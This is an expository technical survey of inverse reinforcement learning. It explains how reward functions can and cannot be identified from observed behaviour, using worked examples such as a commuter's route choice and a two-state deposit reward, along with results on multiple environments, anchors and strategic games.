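# Inferring a reward function from behaviour that can only be observed

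## What the observer sees, and why it cannot ask

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour, which the observer can often only watch. Economists work on it to learn what workers and shoppers value, engineers to reproduce the skill of expert drivers, and signal-processing researchers to find out what an opponent's radar is optimising.

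Imitating behaviour requires only a record of it. The usual reason to infer a reward as well is to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data show almost nothing about how people would behave under a lower one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a team of economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. A model that only copied the observed choices could not have made these predictions.

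### The agent's problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent follows its policy to produce a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, and it aims to maximize the expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + ….

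The value V(s) is that expected total when the agent starts in state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total when it starts in s, takes action a first, and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over the next states s'.

A commuter reaches the same junction every morning and chooses between a lane and a motorway. The lane takes 30 minutes to the office. The motorway takes 10 minutes to a bridge, and the bridge takes another 10 minutes on three mornings in four and 30 on the fourth, when it is jammed. Each minute counts as a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9 for each leg of the journey. The bridge takes 15 minutes on average, so the motorway has Q = −10 + 0.9 × (−15) = −23.5, and the lane has Q = −30. A perfectly rational commuter therefore takes the motorway every day.

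Real commuters sometimes take the lane. The common way to allow for this is to assume a soft-optimal expert, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summing over the actions a.

This V differs slightly from the ordinary one because it includes a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of the agent's policy, scaled by λ. It also makes the probabilities add up to one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a larger λ flattens the choice between actions, and that as λ goes to zero the expert picks the best one. The commuter has no choice to make at the bridge, so the Q values stay as they were. With λ = 5 the commuter takes the motorway on about 79% of mornings, with λ = 20 on about 58%, and with λ = 1 on all but one morning in 666.

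These lapses help an observer work out how much better one action is than another. Taking logarithms gives λ log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'), so if λ is known, the ratio of the two actions' frequencies gives the difference in their values. From a perfectly rational commuter, the observer would learn only that the motorway is at least as good as the lane, not by how much.

Researchers disagree about where the randomness comes from. Economists who work on dynamic discrete choice, which is nearly the same problem, assume that the person always picks the best option but has private reasons that vary from day to day, such as a parcel to drop off along the lane. Many machine-learning papers assume instead that the agent values randomness for its own sake, through the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of a policy. The dispute makes no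 difference to inference from behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts lead to the same equations for Q and π when the private reasons are modelled as suitably scaled random shocks, so no record of states and actions can tell the accounts apart. Both accounts also describe a person who is doing a task, and someone demonstrating it to a pupil may well behave differently. *Showing versus Doing*, which is about teaching by demonstration, uses the soft-optimal formula for the expert who is merely doing the task.

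### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the observer sees the behaviour and usually knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but does not know the reward function r. The problem is older than reinforcement learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and its constraints, asked which criteria would lead to it, and solved some simple cases. The more usual starting point is *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, in which Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for a narrow class: a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear control law, a state the engineer can measure, a quadratic loss, and a single control variable.

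In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour to machine learning researchers. He had humans and animals in mind, whose rewards nobody can see directly. He noted that the problem is ill-posed, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, gave the first algorithms for Markov decision processes and described exactly which rewards fit a given policy.

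Their description covers rewards that depend only on the state, which a vector R can hold with one entry per state. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let P_π be the matrix whose row for each state comes from the action that the expert takes there. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in a few lines. The expert's action must have the largest Q value in every state. The immediate reward R(s) is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is that the expert's action leads to next states at least as valuable on average: P_π V ≥ P_a V. The values satisfy V = R + γP_π V, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this for V gives

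(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where the inequality holds entry by entry. A policy is optimal for R exactly when R satisfies these inequalities. They are linear in R, so a computer can handle them easily.

The inequalities also have an unwanted solution, R = 0, which makes the left side zero for every action, whatever the policy or environment. An agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to prefer one, so any behaviour is optimal. Even when the solution is not trivial, the inequalities can be very weak. Suppose a mouse can enter or stay in either of two rooms, A and B, at will, and always chooses B. The condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A), which does not show how strong the preference is.

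Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but the behaviour gives no reason to prefer that answer to the others that fit. More observation does not rule out the zero reward either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it fits the behaviour seen in any number of experiments, even in environments the observer has designed. They treat it as a harmless exception and ask for identification only when the true reward is not constant.

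### Watching an expert, watching a learner, and asking

Most of the literature assumes that the expert has already settled on a policy and that the observer has a log of states, actions and next states, but no rewards. Kang's examples are workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments, and pilots and drivers at work. The observer can estimate the policy from the log by calculating the share of visits to state s on which the expert took action a. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, calls this classical setting passive. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, describe the classical learner as isolated from the expert and unable to influence it.

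An observer may also observe an agent that is still learning. Such an agent has adjustable parameters θ and an objective J(θ), the expected total reward when it acts with those parameters. It improves by taking small steps along a noisy estimate of the gradient ∇J(θ), the direction in which J rises fastest. Krishnamurthy's example is an adversary's sensor that tunes its own sensing strategy this way. The observer receives a stream of pairs, each containing a parameter setting θₖ and a noisy gradient at that setting, and tries to reconstruct J from them. This is still passive observation, because the agent alone decides where θₖ goes next. But the observer sees more than the final policy that a finished expert would display, because the stream also includes the worse policies the agent passes through and the direction of improvement at each.

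In other settings, the observer can query the agent or intervene. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several kinds of query. The observer may ask what the expert would do in a chosen state, ask for a full demonstration, or show the expert two trajectories and ask which is better. A comparison generally yields less information than a demonstration, but it suits tasks that people find hard to perform well. Amin and Singh let the observer change the environment. If it can impose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as theory allows.

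Mao and colleagues make the observer a second player in the agent's world. In a cooperative game the two share a reward, as when a robot opens doors for a person in a maze and must infer where that person is heading. In a fully competitive game the observer's reward is the negative of the agent's. A car and a pedestrian at a crossing fall in between, since both want to avoid a collision but have different destinations.

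### Why the observer often has to make do with watching

A well-chosen question can settle a lot, but the observer usually cannot ask one. The most common obstacle is that the data are historical. The workers have already taken their jobs and the physicians have treated their patients, so nobody can go back and offer them different options. Rawat and Rust call it a "luxury" to be able to run experiments on how people behave in different environments, and that seems about right for national tax policy or a labour market.

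Other agents will not cooperate. An intruder in a computer network has no reason to answer questions about the target of the attack, and any answer would be unreliable. But the observer can sometimes intervene as well as watch, without the opponent's consent. A defender can change the network's defences and see how the attacker responds, and Krishnamurthy describes a drone that manoeuvres to provoke a response from a hostile radar. An opponent that expects such probing can prepare for it, however, and Krishnamurthy also considers how to design a radar that hides its utility from this kind of inference.

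Animals cannot compare two trajectories on request. A psychologist studying a mouse can at least rebuild the maze, which is one of the cases Amin and Singh have in mind, but someone tracking wild animals cannot change their surroundings in this way. With human experts, the obstacle is more often the effort required of them. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of learning to drive, where an expert can be asked for a few demonstrations and many other drivers can be recorded. Nobody knows how good those other drivers are unless an expert assesses them.

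Finally, an agent may be willing to help but unable to go where the observer wants it. A helicopter pilot, for example, avoids the states in which a demonstration would be most informative. A learning agent is similarly limited because its next parameter setting is determined by its current one, its gradient and the noise, so it cannot jump to a point the observer picks. The observer would like a counterfactual gradient, which is the gradient at a point the observer chooses, but the agent's trajectory may never pass through that point.

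### The difficulties that follow

An observer who cannot ask questions can resolve little of the ambiguity in the Ng and Russell inequalities. Several rewards fit the same behaviour, and some of them predict different behaviour once the environment changes. This is a serious problem if the purpose of inferring the reward was to predict behaviour.

The observer also doesn't know how rational the expert is. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 79% of mornings. If λ is 5, the motorway is better by 6.5 discounted minutes; if λ is 10, it is better by 13. The choices at the junction fit both values, so an observer that could ask would ask the commuter how much time they think the motorway saves.

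The next problem is coverage of the states and actions. Cao and colleagues can recover a soft-optimal policy by counting because, in their setting, every action has positive probability and every state is reachable from every other, so a long enough trajectory contains every pair of state and action many times. That trajectory may have to be very long. At λ = 1 the commuter takes the lane once in 666 working mornings, or roughly once in two and a half years, and an estimate of how bad the lane is would rest on those few trips. A more reliable expert therefore leaves less evidence about the alternatives. If the observer could assume perfect rationality, one visit to each state would reveal the expert's whole policy, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, but that is a strong assumption, and the policy would then carry no information about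 the size of any preference. In states that the expert never visits, a trajectory does not reveal the policy either.

The coverage problem is worse when the observed agent is learning, because the observer doesn't get gradients at the points where it needs them. When θ varies continuously, a noisy trajectory typically has zero probability of passing exactly through a chosen value of θ. The observer can use gradients from nearby points, which introduces some error, or try to rewrite the quantity it is estimating so that the whole trajectory contributes.

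Several kinds of study address these difficulties, and they support different kinds of claim. An identification proof assumes unlimited data and establishes which rewards remain possible, so it doesn't show how much can be learned from a hundred trajectories. An impossibility proof typically exhibits two different agents that behave identically, which no method can tell apart without a further assumption or another source of data. For finite data, an upper bound on sample size gives how many observations are enough for a particular method, often in the worst case, and a lower bound gives how many any method would need. Convergence proofs show that an estimate approaches the right answer as observation continues, sometimes without showing how fast. Constructing an estimator shows that the available data can in principle yield the wanted quantity, though the estimator's random error may be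 too large for practical use. In a simulation, researchers write the reward themselves and can measure the error directly, but they have usually also built an agent that obeys the method's assumptions. Nobody knows the true reward of a real taxi driver or mouse, so studies of recorded behaviour can normally check only whether the inferred reward predicts choices that the researchers left out when inferring it.

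## What unlimited observation can determine

Suppose an observer has watched a soft-optimal expert long enough to know its policy π(a|s) exactly, and also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the randomness λ. Watching the same expert in the same environment for longer would reveal nothing more about the reward. Cao and colleagues showed that what remains unknown about the reward amounts to one number for each state.

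### One free number per state

Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their theorem is that

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s)

is a reward whose soft-optimal policy is π and whose value function is v, and that no other reward has both properties. The expectation is over the next state s' after action a in state s.

Uniqueness is the easier half of the proof. A soft-optimal agent satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Setting V = v and solving for r gives the formula above as the only candidate.

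It remains to check that an agent with this reward really would have value function v and policy π. Let V be the value function the agent would have, which might differ from v. It satisfies

V(s) = λ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + γE[V(s')])/λ), summing over the actions a.

Now substitute the formula for r, and write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the discrepancy. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

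The right-hand side is an average over actions, weighted by the policy. Let M be the largest value of g in any state. The expectation E[g(s')] cannot exceed M, so at the state where g equals M the equation gives exp(M) ≤ exp(γM), and so M ≤ γM. Since γ is less than 1, M cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest value of g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere and V equals v. Substituting this into π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ) gives the policy that the observer started from.

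Counting unknowns gives the same answer less rigorously. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in all. The remaining n numbers are the values v(s) in the theorem, which behaviour does not constrain. The observer can compare Q values within a state but cannot tell how much of each is immediate reward.

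### Two rewards behind one behaviour

For example, an environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always work. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the observer sees the agent choose each action half the time in both states. The natural logarithm of one half is about −0.693. Setting v to zero in both states gives the flat reward in the table below, and setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10 gives the other reward.

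| | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Deposit reward | −0.693 | −9.693 | 0.307 | 9.307 |

Compared with the flat reward, the deposit reward subtracts 9 when the agent enters B, adds 1 for each step it stays there, and adds 10 when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 10 on the next step is worth exactly 9 now, so entering B and then leaving produces no net gain or loss. Staying longer doesn't change this, because the 1 added at each step offsets the delay in receiving the 10. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either action and chooses both equally often, as it does under the flat reward.

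Suppose someone blocks the way out of A, so that choosing switch there leaves the agent in A. With the flat reward, the two actions in A have the same reward and the same consequence, so the agent chooses stay half the time. With the deposit reward, the reward for switching is still 9 lower than for staying, but both actions now leave the agent in A, so it chooses stay with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁹), or about 99.99%. An unlimited record of the original behaviour is equally consistent with both predictions.

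### Potential shaping and the wider family of ambiguities

Subtracting one of these rewards from the other cancels the policy term and leaves γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards. They proved that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. For a soft-optimal expert in a fixed environment, the converse also holds, because the theorem implies that rewards producing the same policy can differ only by potential shaping.

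Economists had this result much earlier. Kang traces it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved that, in dynamic discrete choice, two utility functions that produce the same choice probabilities under the same transitions and discount factor differ only by a potential that depends on the state. Cao and colleagues' theorem is the counterpart for agents with an entropy bonus.

The claim about "every environment" has a condition, though, as the blocked switch shows. Ng, Harada and Russell made the shaping term depend on the state in which the agent actually arrives. If the deposit were deducted on arrival in B, nothing would be deducted when the switch failed, and the agent would still choose stay half the time. The deposit reward in the table instead deducts the deposit whenever the agent chooses switch, even if the switch fails. When switching always works, the two rewards are the same, so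 behaviour cannot distinguish them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward R(s,a,s') depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. A soft-optimal policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which is any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. The commuter in the previous section, for example, might dislike the jammed bridge more and the clear bridge less, but would make the same choice at the junction as long as the average stayed the same. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that cannot occur. An observer who has only trajectories, and not the policy itself, also learns nothing about rewards in states that the agent cannot reach.

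Observing a perfectly rational expert rules out fewer reward functions. Skalse and colleagues describe the possible rewards by letting any function Ψ of the state serve as the value function. In each state, E[R(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] must equal Ψ(s) for the expert's preferred actions and can be any smaller number for every other action. For example, any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

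Skalse and colleagues judge these ambiguities by how the reward will be used. If it will be used to compute a good policy for the same environment, the ambiguity is harmless, since every reward that fits the soft-optimal behaviour has the same best policies there. The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. They prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, one can choose any expected reward for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and some reward function that fits the old behaviour will match all of those choices. In the two-state example, the reward for a failed switch could be −9, 0 or 9, and the agent would then stay almost always, half the time or almost never, respectively.

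That result is about as bad as it could be, and, as they point out, it depends on letting the reward R(s,a,s') vary with the next state s'. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible and only the n numbers v(s) remain undetermined. But the data do not justify that simplification, so the observer has to know from elsewhere that the agent cares about the action itself rather than the state it leads to.

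Other kinds of data are less ambiguous. When a person compares short stretches of trajectory and makes mistakes in the soft-optimal pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Comparisons without mistakes are less informative because they reveal only how the person ranks the stretches. An observer who can't ask for comparisons can't get either kind.

### What the usual normalisations assume

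In practice, researchers need a single reward, so they add a condition that picks one from the family. The simplest condition is that v is constant, which turns the theorem's formula into r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) plus a constant. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods based on maximum entropy impose this condition implicitly, because they assume the expert chooses actions in proportion to exp(r(s,a)). This amounts to assuming that the expert ignores where an action leads. In the two-state example, constant v selects the flat reward.

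Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state, usually at zero. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines, where the fixed action is replacing the engine. Kang proves that this anchor action is enough to recover everything else. For λ = 1, write a₀ for the anchor action. Its own reward is zero, so its Q value is just γE[V(s')], and the soft-optimal formula gives

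V(s) = γE[V(s') | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

V is the only unknown in this equation, and because γ is less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution. The Q values then follow from V and the policy, and the rewards follow from the Q values.

Kang's description of the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction" is correct only within a single environment, where some reward with the anchor at zero will reproduce any soft-optimal policy. It is wrong when the observer uses the reward to predict behaviour under different transitions. Suppose the true reward is the deposit reward, and the observer sets the reward for staying to zero in both states as the anchor. The equation then gives V = 0.693/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93 in both A and B, and every reward comes out as zero. For the blocked switch, the observer therefore predicts that the agent stays half the time, when the correct figure is 99.99%.

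The observer's anchor makes a small error by setting the rewards for staying in A and staying in B equal, when under the deposit reward staying in B earns 1 more per step. An agent that stays collects this difference at every step, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 it adds up to 10, the whole difference in value between the two states. With γ = 0.99, the same error would put the values off by 100. An anchor is therefore safe for predictions of this kind only if the observer knows its reward from another source, such as an invoice for a new engine.

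### A second environment or discount rate

An observer can do better by watching the same preferences at work under different conditions. Suppose two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors, their transition probabilities or both. Use γ, P, π and v for one agent, and γ̃, P̃, π̃ and ṽ for the other. The theorem gives a formula for the reward from each agent's behaviour, and since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree. Setting them equal gives, for every state s and action a,

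v(s) − γE[v(s')] − ṽ(s) + γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] = λ log(π̃(a|s)/π(a|s)),

where Ẽ averages over the second agent's transitions. The right-hand side is known. The left-hand side is linear in the unknown values, so this is an ordinary system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of state and action and two unknowns for each state.

If such a system has a solution at all, its other solutions differ from it by functions w and w̃ that make the left-hand side zero:

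w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every s and a.

Constants always satisfy this, with w̃ = w(1 − γ)/(1 − γ̃), and nobody can rule them out from behaviour because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change any decision. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if w or w̃ is constant in every solution. The value function of at least one agent is then known up to a constant, and substituting it into the theorem's formula gives the reward, also up to a constant.

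The system may also have no solution. It often has many more equations than unknowns, and it will then usually have no solution if the two agents have different rewards. This gives the observer a partial check on its assumption that the agents share a reward.

In the two-state example, a less patient agent settles the question. Let its discount factor be 0.5. If the reward is flat, it still chooses each action half the time. If the reward is the deposit reward, the account no longer pays enough interest to make up for the wait, and the agent stays in A about 98.2% of the time and leaves B just as often. The odds of staying in A are then e⁴ to 1. For this pair of agents the equations reduce to

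v(B) − v(A) = ℓ/(γ − γ̃),

where ℓ is the logarithm of those odds. This gives 4/0.4 = 10, which is the correct difference in value.

Cao and colleagues tried the same thing on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They gave a numerical optimiser the exact policy of an agent with γ = 0.95 and started it from six random points. The optimiser reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards it found were wrong. When they added the policy of an agent with γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward from all six starting points, apart from a constant and small numerical errors. They also proved that two different discount factors are always enough for the one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem with Gaussian noise, which derives from the problem Kalman studied in 1964.

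The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly because it refers to all possible functions w and w̃. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a rank test. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side, then stacks the results for all the actions. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, the highest rank it can have. For three experts the required rank is 3n − 1, and so on.

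If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The stacked differences P_a − P_b between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others must have rank n − 1. In the two-state example, the difference between stay and switch has rank 1, as required. Rolland and colleagues ran the general test on 100 random problems with 18 states and got the required rank of 35 every time. The general test also succeeded on a 100-square grid when the two experts differed only in how often a move went astray.

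Passing the test does not guarantee a usable answer. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. Suppose the other agent in the two-state example has a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5. With the deposit reward, it stays in A about 52.5% of the time. An observer who estimates 51.5% is off by about 0.04 in ℓ, and dividing by γ − γ̃ = 0.01 turns this into an error of 4 in a value difference of 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same error in ℓ would shift the answer by only 0.1.

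For larger problems, Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second-smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constants. Even tiny errors in the transition probabilities can also raise the system's rank and make an unsolvable case look solvable. Rolland and colleagues show that if there are k actions and each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true system passes the rank test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

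### Waiting for variation

The observer in these theorems still has to come across a suitable second environment, whereas Amin and Singh's observer can build whatever environments it needs. Their agent is perfectly rational, and its reward depends only on the state. The observer first offers the agent a choice between two states, with one action to stay in the current state and another to move to the other. The observer can test many pairs at once, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. In every remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to place every reward within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best.

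The scale of the rewards remains unknown, because a perfectly rational agent behaves the same way if all its rewards double. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational and regard it as a matter of units. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, and their procedure removes it. A soft-optimal agent's mistakes also reveal the scale, if the observer knows λ.

A passive observer has to wait for variation to turn up. For example, a city may close a bridge, a new law may change what happens to people who default on a loan, or two groups of drivers with similar tastes may live in towns with different roads. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, which they consider natural in finance, where conditions shift constantly. The expert must adapt fully to each change and keep the same reward throughout, which is a lot to assume when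 the observer may have to wait years. Variation in patience poses another difficulty, because an agent's discount factor can't be observed directly.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward when the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves by itself whatever the agent does, such as the weather. A commuter may dislike rain, but their choice of route doesn't affect whether it rains, so a penalty for rainy days lowers the value of every action equally and never changes the choice. For the same reason, the failure is often harmless. An observer who gets the commuter's dislike of rain wrong will still predict the route correctly in any town where commuters cannot change the weather.

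This suggests trying to recover less than the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits the behaviour in the first two also yields the right policy in the third. They give a rank test for this as well, which in effect checks whether watching an expert in the third environment would add information about the reward. In a grid where wind pushes the agent about, no number of experts identified the reward. But after four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, more experts added no information, and the observer could predict behaviour under any other distribution.

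Their example from finance is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. With 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Data from two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, nevertheless generalised to a level of 0.6. Once they added an assumption not drawn from the firm's behaviour, that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), the observer could recover the weights exactly.

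### Deadlines and rewards that ignore the action

Two special cases allow an observer to learn the reward from one environment and one discount factor. In one, the agent's policy changes as a deadline approaches, and the observer can use those changes much as it would use a second environment. At the last step, only the immediate reward and any terminal payoff matter. For example, an agent with the deposit reward and no terminal payoff would not switch out of A on its last move, because it would have no time to get its deposit back.

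Cao and colleagues prove that the time-varying policy determines the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change with time, the observer knows the terminal payoff, and two further conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every state by the final decision, and different sequences of actions must divide its time among the n states in n linearly independent ways. A horizon of d + 1 steps is enough if transitions are deterministic and the agent can both stay in its initial state and reach every other state within d moves, so two steps are enough for the example with A and B. The result extends Kim and colleagues' earlier work on deterministic problems. If the reward may vary with time, the full ambiguity returns, with one free number for each state at each time before the deadline.

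The other case is a reward that depends on the state alone. All the actions in a state then have the same immediate reward, so any preference between them must come from where they lead. This gives equations for v directly:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s') | s,a] − E[v(s') | s,b]).

With the uniform policy in the two-state example, the left side is zero, so v(A) equals v(B) and the reward must be constant. In general, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant when only constant functions of the state have, in each state, the same expected next value under every action. This is the same rank condition that Rolland and colleagues found for two discount factors.

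Unlike an anchor within a single environment, the assumption that reward depends only on the state limits which behaviour a reward can explain. An agent that chose stay 70% of the time in both A and B would have to value A above B and B above A, so no such reward could explain its choices. The assumption also rules out, from the start, the deposit reward and any penalty attached to an action itself, such as for fuel, effort or the price of an engine.

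Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on a state-only reward. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of an imitating policy, and divides the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that even when training succeeds completely, the score equals log π(a|s), which the observer could have obtained by counting. Recovering a reward from that score without shaping ambiguity requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, states that are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training that reaches its exact solution.

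### Carrying a reward to a new environment

Practitioners often have demonstrations from one environment and need a policy for another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, using the example of drivers on a closed test track and a car that must drive on city streets. The two environments share a reward but may differ in transitions, discount factor and randomness. The observer also has transitions from the new environment, without rewards, which need not come from an expert.

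Hao and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, which they call the anchor policy. If that policy always takes the same action, the action is called an anchor action. Once the averages are fixed, the demonstrations determine a single reward and the new environment has a single soft-optimal policy, so the remaining problem is statistical. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries any error left in the equation for the demonstrations into the plan. They propose solving the equations for both environments together and prove that this cancels the leading effect of that error. Sampling error from both sets of transitions remains, and the demonstrations must adequately cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment.

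With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer, so solving the equations together does not correct a badly chosen anchor. In the two-state example, an observer who sets the average reward of stay and switch to zero in each state will obtain a flat reward by either method. If the true reward is the deposit reward, both methods will converge on the wrong policy for the blocked switch. Solving the equations together uses the data more efficiently once somebody has chosen which reward to transfer, but that choice still requires outside knowledge or behaviour from a second environment.

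### When the environment includes another player

An agent's environment may include another agent, and changing that opponent has the same effect as changing the transition probabilities. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower responds. Their main application is wildlife protection, with rangers as the leader and poachers as the follower. The rangers want to infer what the poachers want so that they can choose a better patrol.

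When the patrol is fixed, the poachers' choices depend only on each site's average reward, weighted by how often the rangers patrol each place. Suppose the rangers split their time equally between north and south. Poachers who don't care about being caught and find both sites equally good will divide their visits evenly. So will poachers who gain 5 at an unguarded site and lose 5 at a guarded one, since both sites average zero. If the rangers then move permanently to the north, the first group will still divide its visits evenly, while the second will almost always go south (taking λ = 1).

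The leader could have told these two kinds of poacher apart by using a different patrol. Bergerault and colleagues construct a harder game in which this is not possible with any single fixed policy. However many responses the leader records to that policy, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's final policy will come within a certain distance of the best one. This is true even though the leader only has to learn enough to play well, not recover the follower's reward exactly.

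Their remedy is to let the leader choose its policies to learn from the follower's responses. If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, then after K rounds the leader's loss compared with the best policy is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. In the hardest games, no method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K. An outsider who only watches rangers and poachers cannot choose the patrols, and so will learn about the poachers' aims only as fast as the rangers happen to vary them.

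## When the expert's rationality is unknown

In the previous section, the observer knew exactly how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, and even then could not determine one number per state. Nobody knows exactly how people turn rewards into behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student most likely underestimated the work, but a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later could have behaved the same way.

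### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents all of an agent's skill, biases and mistakes as a function called a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). As in the previous section, the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

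Every reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, an observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour.

Suppose the commuter from the first section takes the motorway every morning. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | The commuter, on this account |
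|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | −1 per minute | Wants to save time |
| Picks the best action | 1 for the motorway, 0 for the lane | Likes the motorway for its own sake |
| Picks the worst action | −1 for the motorway, 0 for the lane | Dislikes the motorway and always takes it |
| Picks the worst action | 1 per minute | Wants to lose time and always fails |
| Takes the motorway regardless | 0 | Wants nothing |

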